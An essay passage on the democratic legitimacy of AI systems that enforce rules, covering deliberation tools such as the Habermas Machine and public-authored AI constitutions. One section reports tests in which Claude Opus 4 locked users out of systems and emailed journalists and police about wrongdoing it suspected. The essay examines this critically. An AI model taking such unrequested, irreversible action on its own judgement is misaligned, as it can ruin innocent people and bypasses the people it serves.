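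Roger Brownsword objects to making it impossible to break rules. He thinks a moral community wants its members to do the right thing for the right reason, which they can hardly do if the wrong thing is impossible. Zittrain agrees that when a system controls everything people do, they cannot tell whether they behave well from character or because they have no alternative. This argument is weak for serious wrongs such as murder, because preventing them matters more than letting people choose not to commit them.

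How strong these objections are depends on the rule. Rich's main example is a device that would measure the alcohol in a driver's breath or skin and stop the car from starting if the driver were drunk. In 2009 accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States, and in 2010 police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving. Even a first arrest can cost a driver over 10,000 dollars. The device could save lives and spare many people a criminal record. Few people would drive drunk to make a political point, so little legitimate protest would be lost. A limit of 5,000 kilometres is different, because the people it hurts most have reasonable objections to it.

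It also matters whether the system detects breaches or prevents them. Protesters who break a law openly usually expect to be caught, so perfect detection does not defeat their purpose, but it does threaten people who break a bad law in private. When Britain still punished sex between men, the police missed most of it, and men who had lived with partners for years were evidence that the law did harm and prevented none. If the police had found and prosecuted every couple, there would have been less of this evidence.

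Zittrain records a reply to this argument, that people who live under the rule of law should respect laws they dislike and try to get them repealed, instead of celebrating how hard those laws are to enforce. This is a good answer to a driver who simply wants to avoid a fine, but it is less convincing for 10,000 night workers in a city of a million, who may never win a vote and may need a court case to make anyone notice them.

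### Human discretion can be unfair too

Enforcement that depends on people can fail if they refuse to take part. Zittrain mentions police who will not fire on a crowd and officials who leak evidence of abuse. He compares a smoking ban applied by the owner of each bar and restaurant with one enforced by smoke detectors in every public place that report to a central office. The first needs the cooperation of thousands of people and would soon fail if most of them thought it absurd, whereas the second needs only a few people and could survive almost universal contempt.

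*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a broader version of this argument by the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who argue that AI erodes the expertise and human connection that make institutions legitimate, even when it works as intended. Robodebt is a reason not to rely too heavily on such connections. According to the Australian government's statement, public servants were among those who repeatedly raised concerns about the scheme, and ministers dismissed or ignored them.

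Human connection also does little for people whom officials despise. An officer who can let a nurse off because she looks tired can also stop one group of drivers more often than another. Zittrain accepts that traffic-light cameras may be fairer in this respect, because a driver cannot earn special treatment by being rich or white. This holds only if the rule and the data are fair. A camera treats all drivers at its junction alike, but the council may have put most of its cameras in poor districts.

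*Power in the Loop*, a study presented in August 2026, found that some people do prefer machines for this reason. It examined China's COVID-19 Health Code, which combined an algorithm's estimate of each person's risk with decisions by officials. Respondents judged quarantine orders in cases where they were confident they posed no risk. Some orders came from a big-data model alone, while others involved officials in the final decision. Respondents were less likely to call an order reasonable when officials had taken part, even after the researchers accounted for trust in the local and central government.

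Women, members of ethnic minorities and people with a rural *hukou*, the household registration that limits access to city services, were significantly more likely to consider full automation the more legitimate option. The study suggests they expected officials to discriminate against them. Communist Party members were more likely to consider human involvement legitimate, which fits their better access to officials who can do them favours.

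These results concern perceived legitimacy, so they cannot show that automated quarantine was actually legitimate. The researchers measured legitimacy partly by people's willingness to express discontent, and people may complain less about a machine because they think complaining to it is pointless. The findings also might not carry over to a democracy where residents can take officials to court. But they undermine the assumption that adding a human to an automated decision always makes it more acceptable. If the city's officers have a record of prejudice, putting one of them in charge of exemptions could make the nurse trust the system less.

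### An AI that reports wrongdoing unasked

An AI system may also start enforcing rules on its own initiative. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's May 2025 report of "high-agency behavior" in tests of its model Claude Opus 4. Testers put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, let it run commands on a computer, and gave it an instruction such as "take initiative". It then frequently took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law-enforcement officials.

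Anthropic had seen such behaviour in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4 was more prone to it, according to the technology site BGR. The company said that intervening in this way might be appropriate in theory, but that the model could go wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. It advised caution about instructions that encourage bold action in ethically doubtful situations. The tests do not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the testers had invented the wrongdoing, given the model access and encouraged it to act.

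Reporting a crime is easier to defend than locking someone out of a computer. An AI system that sends evidence to the police leaves the decision to people with the authority to investigate, whereas one that locks out the suspect has already imposed a penalty. On Darwall's account, any member of the moral community may hold a wrongdoer responsible, and a human employee who finds evidence of fraud needs nobody's permission to be indignant about it. But she can get into trouble for a reckless accusation, which gives her a reason to check her facts. The AI system faces no such consequence, and a mass email to journalists may ruin an innocent person before anyone investigates.

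Another argument against unrequested reports is that serious crime is rare, so even an accurate model could send mostly mistaken ones. Suppose companies give a model a million tasks in a year, and 100 of them involve serious crime. If the model recognises 99 per cent of these crimes and sees crime in 1 per cent of innocent tasks, it sends 99 justified reports and 9,999 mistaken ones. Only about one report in a hundred would be correct. The police would probably stop reading the reports, including the justified ones.

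*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations. It makes exceptions where mistakes would do serious harm, where an individual's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Unrequested enforcement seems to meet all three conditions. A false accusation can destroy a career, a model that sees only part of a company's files may mistake a training exercise for fraud, and a dishonest competitor could plant forged documents for the model to find. By this standard, a firm rule against a model acting on its own suspicions is safer than letting it decide when it has enough evidence.

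Such a rule would sometimes have terrible consequences, because a model might find proof of a real crime and take no action outside the company. It could still refuse to help and tell its user why. People could also authorize it in advance to report suspicions through a proper channel, such as a named auditor. The city could set up a similar channel for the system that times its traffic lights. If the system inferred that residents wanted less driving, it could send the council a proposal for retiming the lights and leave them unchanged until someone replied.

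## Deliberative democracy and decisions handed to an AI

If a traffic system sends the council a proposal instead of retiming the lights itself, people still have to discuss the proposal and decide. Deliberative democrats think this discussion is essential because they believe laws are legitimate when they come from free and equal citizens giving one another reasons. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out the best-known version of the theory in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992).

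Habermas's discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Such discourse is open to anyone concerned, lets them raise any objection, and allows nobody to win by threats or rank. A law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process of this kind. Citizens whose interests conflict can still agree on a fair compromise.

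Habermas also thinks that people who have to obey the law should be able to see themselves as its authors. The nurse can be a co-author of the driving limit without having drafted it or voted for it. She is one if she could put her case to the council before it decided, the council had to answer it, and she can still press for a change. A majority vote therefore ends the discussion only temporarily.

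### Why a good result is not enough

Suppose an AI system calculates every resident's driving allowance, and the council adopts the list without reading it. By luck, the allowances are the same ones residents would have agreed on after a year of argument. The list might seem legitimate under Habermas's principle, because the principle says "could" and residents could have agreed to the list.

Habermas's theory does not allow a council to replace residents' discussion with an AI system's prediction of what they would agree to, because the theory has no standard for a correct result apart from the discussion itself. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that on his account people can only presume that a fair procedure has produced a reasonable result, and must be free to revisit it. The council could check the prediction only by holding the discussion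 it had skipped. The residents would also have had no part in making the rule, however good it was.

A critic may answer that real councils also fail the test. Few residents take part in any debate, and people in other countries harmed by the city's emissions have no say. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to let more people into the discussion. An AI system that estimated what foreigners would say might remind councillors of foreigners' interests, but it would still represent people who had not asked it to.

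Habermas divides democracy into two tracks. In the first, people in cafés, associations and newspapers raise problems and form opinions without having to decide anything. In the second, parliaments, courts and agencies turn some of these opinions into binding decisions, which they must justify in public. An AI system that summarised night workers' complaints would help with the first track, but if it set their driving limits, it would be making binding decisions that somebody would have to justify.

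### Lafont's objection to blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against proposals to improve political decisions by bypassing most citizens.

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under, or can effectively contest those they cannot endorse.
2. People who defer blindly must follow decisions whose reasons they cannot judge and which they cannot influence.
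3. Therefore people who have to defer blindly do not govern themselves, even if the decisions are good.

Lafont applies this to rule by experts and to small groups of randomly chosen citizens who would decide for everyone else. Revel and Pénigaud extend it to AI. They think that if people believed a system was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement, so power granted conditionally would become unconditional in practice.

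People can defer to a decision and still question it. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can ask questions, get a second opinion and change doctors. Residents who lose a vote must obey a rule they reject, but they know the arguments for it and can keep disputing them. The nurse would be worse off than the patient or the residents if the system lowered her limit to 4,700 kilometres in October without giving a reason, and she had no one to appeal to.

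Adding an explanation might not help. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models are good at plausibly justifying whatever someone asks them to. The October notice might cite winter smog even if smog had played no part in the calculation. The nurse can check this only if refuting the reason has consequences. If she shows that there is no smog and the limit stays at 4,700 kilometres, smog was not the reason for the limit.

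Lafont also objects to shortcuts on practical grounds. She thinks good policies work only if citizens change their attitudes and do their part, so a government that acts without persuading them will not get the results it wants. AI enforcement weakens this objection, because an ignition lock works on drivers who have not changed their minds. But it makes her moral objection more pressing, since a government that no longer needs people's cooperation has less reason to persuade them.

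### People set the goals and the AI applies them

One proposed solution is for residents to deliberate about goals and for an AI system only to enforce what they decide. This resembles Henrik Skaug Sætra's defence of AI technocracy, in which people keep control of fundamental goals. If the residents made the goal clear enough, it would be their own, and the system would have nothing left to decide.

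Suppose the residents, after a long and fair debate, adopt a limit of 5,000 kilometres per car and exempt "necessary journeys to work". The nurse drives 40 kilometres on each of her 230 shifts, and 130 of those shifts end after the last bus. Whether her commute counts as necessary depends on why the residents wanted the exemption.

| Purpose of the exemption | Kilometres that count | Nurse's charge |
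|---|---|---|
| Help people who have no other way to travel | 4,000 | 0 euros |
| Keep essential services running | 0 | 0 euros |
| Allow only journeys that nobody could avoid, even by moving house | 9,200 | 2,100 euros |

A barman who drives the same distance to the same shifts would pay nothing if the exemption were for people without a bus, but 2,100 euros if it were for essential services. The residents may never have chosen between these purposes, because nobody mentioned barmen in the debate. An AI system that rules on his case has to choose, and its choice also affects people who never applied for an exemption. If it exempts 40,000 drivers instead of 10,000, each covering 9,200 kilometres, and keeps the city's total distance the same, the limit for everyone else falls from about 4,914 kilometres to 4,635.

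Following the legal theorist Klaus Günther, Habermas distinguished between justifying a norm and applying it. A norm can be valid in general and still be the wrong one for a particular case, so whoever applies it has to consider all the relevant facts and hear the people involved. He also thought citizens should take part when officials have to weigh values to carry out a vague law. His theory therefore rules out a strict division between people who deliberate and a machine that applies the results.

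*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of American rules for allocating kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. It raised questions about whether it was unfair to old people, ignored medical urgency or disadvantaged some demographic groups. After public consultations and many rounds of comments, officials adopted a new algorithm that weighed ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

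The kidney case suggests that a division of labour can work if difficult cases go back to people. Once the council had settled the purpose of the exemptions, the city's system could grant them to nurses and refer the first barman's case to the council. Someone would also have to check a random sample of the cases it did not refer, because it would not refer a difficult case that it had misclassified as routine. A process as slow as the kidney reform would be of little use to a city with a 2035 target, so supporters of deliberation have good reason to want tools that make it faster.

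### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI tool for democratic deliberation called the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in the United Kingdom used it. Small groups, usually of five, spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

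1. Participants privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election between the drafts.
3. Participants ranked the leading drafts, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Participants privately criticised the winner. The system wrote revised statements, which they also ranked.
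5. Participants chose between the original winner and the best revision.

In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revision 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, revisions did better when the system was given the criticisms than when it was not, so people were not just favouring the latest version.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that the others preferred to the machine's. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more than with the mediators' after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result might not hold for professionals.

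Using the machine also brought groups closer to agreement. The gap between the larger and smaller sides' shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not rise among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups that preferred a human mediator's statement seemed to converge too, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

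Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. In divided groups, the smaller side averaged 29 per cent of the members. According to an analysis of the wording, that side's opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, the larger side gained support during the discussion more often than the smaller side.

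A sample of 200 people representative of the British population used the machine in three weekly sessions. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine cannot check facts, so it can turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.

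### Agreement without conversation

Sætra has defended technocracy, but he is much less enthusiastic about this machine. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he accepts the study's statistics but denies that it measured deliberation. He imagines citizens sitting in separate pods, making policy by talking only to the machine. They would never have to face someone who disagreed with them, and he thinks people come to understand one another's values through such friction. The study did not measure whether participants gained respect, trust or empathy, so it can't show whether they reconciled their differences or just agreed on wording that hid them. Sætra also worries that the system would become a "consensus machine", with people no longer questioning statements that seem neutral because a machine wrote them.

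In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine misrepresents Habermas. Habermas holds that people in a discussion must be open to agreeing but may finish without agreement, and that any decision they reach remains open to challenge. Because the machine is designed to produce a statement people will endorse, he thinks it treats failure to agree as a fault. Participants write and rank, but never defend a view to someone who rejects it. They did not choose the topics either. A language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

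His criticism of the topics applies more to the experiments than to the machine, as he partly concedes, because a city could let residents choose the questions. The machine also does not have to hide disagreement. Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". For example, the night workers and the suburban drivers could both accept a statement of exactly what divided them.

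A more serious problem is that the study never compared the machine with an ordinary conversation. People who read one another's opinions could not reply, and the human mediators dealt with each person separately. The study shows that a mediator's statement brings people closer together than silent reading does, but a conversation might also have done this, or might have taught them more while leaving them just as divided.

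*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, apparently by some of the machine's designers, replies to Sætra. It concedes that the method leaves out much of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that come from meeting in person, and that a policy might fail in practice without them. It argues that research should determine whether a good proposal needs them. It also says that keeping people apart can make them more honest, and that participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Above all, it argues that critics should consider the people small meetings leave out.

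The case for using the machine with large groups depends on a method that nobody had tested when the essay appeared. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then between groups of ten tables, and finally between those groups. A city of a million would need six rounds instead of three. If each round kept 90 per cent of minority objections, about 53 per cent would remain after six. Residents could inspect the statements at each level to see where an objection disappeared, but the essay warns that large groups might end up with bland statements with little content.

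### Reading a collective will from data

The Habermas Machine and Polis are deliberative technologies, tools that help large groups exchange and compare views. Taiwan used Polis to consult the public on rules for Uber. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software then uses the votes to look for groups of like-minded people and for statements that several groups support.

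In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose a much more ambitious use of such tables. They define the will of humanity as everyone's considered preferences about all possible futures, and want governments and powerful AI systems to act on it. They acknowledge that turning the table into a decision requires a rule for combining preferences, but they do not say which rule is right. An enforcer connected to such a table may therefore still need a separate mandate, even if it is meant to carry out what people want.

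That choice can change the result. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters that could arise when the city shares out emissions. Four residents prefer equal shares per car, then equal shares per resident, then an auction. Two prefer shares per resident, then the auction, then shares per car. One prefers the auction, then shares per resident, then shares per car. If the option with the most first choices wins, the city adopts shares per car. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, shares per resident beat shares per car by nine points to eight.

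Tools for finding common ground also involve choices of this kind. In another of Revel and Pénigaud's examples, 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve one statement, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve another. Software that looks for support across party lines ranks the second statement higher, even though fewer people approve it if the parties are the same size.

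Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will has no definite content for a better algorithm to discover, and that tools can only offer reasonable but fallible pictures of it. They propose "AI Reflectors", language models that would question people privately about their views, offer counterarguments, and summarise where a population agrees and where it can't. They want citizens to use the summary to see possible directions. They think making it binding would disempower the people whose views it summarised.

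One of Revel and Pénigaud's reasons is that everyone can understand how a vote gives each person equal weight, but nobody can easily check whether a language model considered every contribution equally. Another is that a language model cannot be held morally responsible for how it applies a principle. Judges and elected officials are supposed to care about the principles they uphold, so people can blame them for misapplying them. A model generates a probable response and is not liable for it. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that current models are too inconsistent to express a single position, as a company or a state can.

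People also invent reasons after the event, as Revel and Pénigaud admit, and models may become more consistent. Researchers can test models for consistency. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that includes a study by Veri and colleagues of whether models can hold a coherent view of the arguments in a discussion. But even a perfectly consistent model would have no liability, so an official would have to answer for its decisions and could not do so just by reading out the model's explanation.

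### What AI can add to public discussion

AI may help deliberation more if it does not decide anything. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), by De Liddo and colleagues, sets out a way to design tools with the people who will use them, on the principle that AI should augment human abilities, not replace them. According to Pournaras and colleagues, such tools could help communities keep track of arguments, evidence and unresolved tensions over time, and make trade-offs easier to see. In the city, a public record could link the night workers' exemption to the arguments for it, so that a new council would know why the exemption existed before abolishing it. A simulation could show how much each new exemption would lower everyone else's limit.

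AI could also help more people take part. Public debate favours those who know the right vocabulary, and Sharoff suggests in a chapter of the same handbook that AI can put official language into plainer words and help people turn everyday experience into arguments. A nurse who cannot attend an evening council meeting could dictate her objection after her shift, in her own language. Revel and Pénigaud add that typically only 8 to 13 per cent of people accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, whereas an online tool could in principle collect everyone's views. But the AI might make the nurse's argument blander, get facts wrong or persuade her of something else while helping her write.

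These uses partly meet two of Habermas's requirements, that everyone affected can contribute and that the relevant reasons are available to all. They do not ensure that anyone listens. If the council receives 50,000 comments and reads a one-page summary, no one has had to answer the nurse's comment. The council could reply publicly to each main objection and let her challenge the reply, and an AI system could track which objections were still unanswered.

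However good the record, residents are co-authors of a rule only if they can change it when the council's answers fail, and if people they can hold responsible make the decision. These conditions allow a system to sort comments, predict effects and draft compromises, but they don't allow its summary to automatically become next month's driving limit. Even if every resident contributed to the summary, none of them could have known what they were agreeing to.

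## How a democracy could authorise an AI enforcer

The council could write down what the AI enforcer may do and put that text to a vote, so that residents would know what they were agreeing to. This would be democratic authorisation, in which the people subject to a power grant it through a procedure that gives each of them an equal say. The referendum on halving emissions set a target but gave nobody new powers to enforce it.

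### When automation needs a new grant of power

A council may already have the right to fine drivers. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, assume that a legitimate power does not need authorising again just because software helps to exercise it. But they think automation needs new authorisation if it brings in a new decision-maker or changes what an existing one can do. COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, did both. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over who stays in jail before trial, and it let judges rely on scores that are hard to examine.

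If the city's supplier chooses how much evidence proves a breach, the supplier is a new decision-maker, even if its staff never meet a driver. The council's power also changes if the council used to catch one breach in twenty and can now catch them all.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often mistake other virtues for legitimacy. Fairness, accuracy, efficiency and expertise concern how well someone uses a power, and do not explain why that person is entitled to it. These virtues can still justify a particular use of power. For example, Stone and Mittelstadt say the state in apartheid South Africa was justified in enforcing the law against murder, although the regime was illegitimate.

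The public can accept an institution that is not legitimate. People thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until they learned what the companies had been doing. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, calculations look objective, and companies keep their methods secret. Both still think public opinion is worth measuring, since disapproval can force an institution to change.

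*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean this public recognition, which this report calls perceived legitimacy. Abiri agrees that good performance does not secure it. He wants rules to come from bodies that people already regard as authoritative, officials to give reasons in a familiar form, and anyone affected by a decision to be able to have it reconsidered. A council would have reason to adopt these measures even if they did not improve anyone's opinion of it.

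### Consent, public reason and voting

Consent can make power legitimate only if it is informed and voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that people subject to automated decisions can usually give such consent. They may not know that a system is assessing them, and a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. A parent might find a school that admits pupils without an algorithm, but it may be too far away. Poor people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so consent is least likely to be valid where people most need protection. In the city, a resident with savings can buy an electric car or move house, but the nurse may not be able to do either.

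Defenders of consent could appeal to weaker forms of it. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish explicit consent from tacit consent, which people supposedly give by obeying, and hypothetical consent, which they would give under fair conditions. Tacit consent does not help much here, because staying in the city is weak evidence of consent from someone who cannot afford to leave. Hypothetical consent may show that a rule is reasonable, but it does not grant anyone a power. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent suits low-stakes systems. Reminders that residents sign up for would be an example.

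Rawls's requirement of public reason leaves too many questions open. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a program that predicts reoffending. Its designers must decide how many people who would not reoffend to detain to avoid releasing others who would. The city faces a similar choice over its ban on dumping rubbish. A stricter standard of proof might reduce wrongful penalties from 9,800 to 980 but let 5,000 more offenders escape. Reasonable residents could disagree about whether that is worth it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason may work better where a system has become part of society's basic institutions, or where everyone subject to it has similar values, as in some professions.

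They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation because it can work when people still disagree. They argue that living together always limits people's freedom, so the real objection is to some people having power over others. Giving everyone equal influence over the decision meets that objection.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that because millions of people cannot vote on every system, elected representatives can decide for them, provided that voters choose between clear policies and can challenge what their representatives do. Voters do not need technical expertise either. In insurance, for example, parliaments set capital requirements and ban discrimination, and insurers calculate premiums within those limits. Real democracies do not give everyone equal influence, because wealthy people are more likely to be heard. But Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so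 an imperfect vote still confers some legitimacy.

The comparison with insurance is helpful but incomplete, because drivers cannot switch enforcers the way customers can often switch insurers. Some choices that seem technical, such as the standard of proof for dumping rubbish, also involve the same disagreements that make public reason inadequate. The council would have to settle those choices itself and leave only the rest to experts.

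### What central banks can teach the city

Democracies already let unelected people make important decisions. Many central banks, for example, set interest rates without asking parliament. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former senior official at the Bank of England, tries to work out when this is acceptable. He rejects the idea that expertise is enough, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. He thinks credible commitment is a better reason. Some policies work only if people believe the government will stick to them, and politicians who need votes are tempted to break their promises.

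The driving charge is such a policy. Suppose a driver would pay 1,000 euros a year for exceeding her limit, and an electric car would cost her 3,000 euros more overall but free her from the charge. If she expects the charge to last six years, she would save 3,000 euros by switching. If she expects the council to abolish it after next year's election, she would lose 2,000 euros by switching, so she keeps her old car.

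Tucker's argument relies on officials who have no election to win and who want to protect their professional reputations. An AI system meets the first condition but not the second. The system's supplier may want to please the council to get its contract renewed. The system would make the council's promise more believable only if councillors could not quietly change its settings before an election.

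Tucker sets three conditions for delegating a decision to an independent agency:

- the public broadly agrees on the purpose;
- elected politicians would have trouble making a believable commitment;
- the agency does not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values.

The city's target may fail the first condition, because 40 per cent of voters opposed it. Tucker contrasts environmental policy with financial stability, presumably because people disagree more about the purpose of environmental policy. Dividing up the remaining emissions fails the third condition because it decides who gains and who loses, so the council would have to set the allowances. The council has a better case for delegating the level of the charge, which works somewhat like an interest rate, as long as it limits how high the charge can go.

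Tucker also wants elected representatives, after public debate, to set a clear goal against which they can check progress. He criticises mandates such as the American broadcasting regulator's duty to serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains that a mandate should preferably contain one goal, and should rank its goals if it has several. If the council told its system to reduce emissions, traffic and heart disease without ranking them, the system could justify almost any charge by giving one goal more weight.

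The agency must publish the principles it will follow and restrict people's freedom no more than its goal requires. It must also disclose enough for the legislature to decide whether to keep, amend or abolish the arrangement. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank, so legislators can judge their work only after a bank fails. Councillors would be in the same position if a supplier kept the city's system secret for commercial reasons.

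Two of Tucker's other conditions are awkward for an AI. He wants a committee to decide by majority vote after discussion, partly because open disagreement among its members informs public debate. A single system produces one answer, though the council could require forecasts from several rival models and publish them all. He also wants governments to settle in advance what happens when an agency could help in an emergency but has reached the limit of its powers. During a week of dangerous smog, the council, but not the system itself, could vote to give the system a temporary power to raise the charge.

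### A chain of appointments back to the people

Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that under German constitutional law, an act of government should ideally have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy requires that the act's content go back to a decision of the elected legislature, and that any interference with freedom or property have an explicit basis in a statute. Personal legitimacy requires that the official who acts owe her position to a series of appointments that goes back through the government to parliament, and so to the voters.

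According to Tucker, the law formally allows no independent agency except the central bank, although practice may be looser. Engel notes that private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise.

A law that states what an AI system must do could give the system's decisions a substantive basis, provided the system follows it. Engel reports an experiment in which four language models faced dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When researchers told the models which moral theory to follow, Gemini adapted readily, Llama barely changed, and Claude was hard to move towards utilitarian reasoning. The council therefore could not assume that its system would follow a mandate just because it had been instructed to. It would have to test the system on cases where the mandate conflicts with the model's usual behaviour.

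Personal legitimacy is harder for an AI to have. The council could appoint the system by resolution, but an appointee is supposed to be someone who can answer for what she does, and the system cannot. Software also changes in ways that officials do not. If the supplier installs a new model in March, a system that nobody appointed starts deciding cases under the old name.

Not every automated decision raises this problem. Traffic lights replaced police officers at junctions, as Engel mentions, but nobody thinks the lights hold public office, because they carry out officials' plans. German administrative law makes a similar distinction. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate a decision only where a legal provision permits it and the law leaves no room for discretion or judgement. Under this rule, software could calculate a charge from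 a fixed rate and a car's annual distance, but it could not decide whether the nurse's commute was "necessary". An AI can therefore be an instrument without holding office. If the city makes it a delegate, a properly appointed official would have to adopt its decisions as her own.

### Attempts to let the public write the rules

An enforcer built on a general-purpose language model would also follow principles its developer chose. Some developers use Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, called a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a company cannot give a constitution public authority, however good its principles are. As a thought experiment, he proposes that each country write its own AI constitution and require developers of the most powerful models to train them on it.

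The government would first teach the public about AI and then collect proposals through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts and representatives would draft the principles in private so that they could bargain candidly. The public would then approve or reject the draft, perhaps in a referendum. AI courts would apply the principles to disputes. If a court found that a lending system had unfairly refused loans to people from minority districts, developers would train later models on the case.

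Abiri accepts that this would do little to explain individual decisions. The nurse might know that the constitution requires fair treatment of night workers, and even have voted for it, but still be unable to find out why the system refused her. A court ruling might also come too late to help her, since developers cannot retrain a model after every case.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried public authorship on a small scale. Using the consultation tool Polis, 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative by age, sex, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They also removed or rewrote many proposals, leaving 275. They removed a proposal that the AI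 report illegal activity because they considered it irrelevant, since a new constitution could not give the model that ability.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the researchers required more than a simple majority. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers multiplied together the shares of the two groups that agreed with a principle. A principle needed a score of about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85 per cent support in each group. If 80 per cent of 250,000 voters in the centre and 40 per cent of 250,000 in the suburbs supported the city's target, it would win 60 per cent of the vote but score only 0.32.

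This method protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. A sample of 1,000 residents would include about ten of the city's 10,000 night workers, probably too few for the software to identify as a separate group.

Huang and colleagues found that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well in language and mathematics. This counts in favour of the public's principles, but the participants could not make anyone adopt them. Anthropic later chose to add one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

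More recent exercises have also been advisory. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. OpenAI still decides what the document contains, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

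Canada consulted people about AI policy on a larger scale in October 2025, when it received more than 11,000 submissions for its national AI strategy. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, officials used several language models to sort about 64,000 responses by theme, and aimed to classify at least 90 per cent correctly. Even if they met that target, up to about 6,400 responses could have been put under the wrong theme. The summary reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" certain points but did not give the number who had made them.

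Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published findings from a call for evidence on AI in healthcare and from wider research that included public discussion sessions. 760 people and institutions contributed to the call, and the findings will inform a commission's recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that a European Citizens' Panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states discussed AI among other subjects. The panel made 23 recommendations, which will "inform" the European Commission's work.

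*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions for AI models from those that companies, researchers and members of the public submit. The group would have some real power, because developers that ignored its choice would lose federal contracts that required one of the three. Even this would not authorise the city's enforcer, because a constitution that requires a model to be fair and honest does not give it the power to fine anyone.

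### Whether people cooperate more with a rule they chose

Voting on a rule may make people more willing to follow it. The economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this in an experiment published in 2010. Students in groups of four played a game in pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60.

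After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperator. The fine reduced that player's earnings from 60 points to 48, so cooperating became the better reply to a cooperative partner. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or chose the rule itself. The researchers could therefore compare people who voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group's vote or the computer had imposed it.

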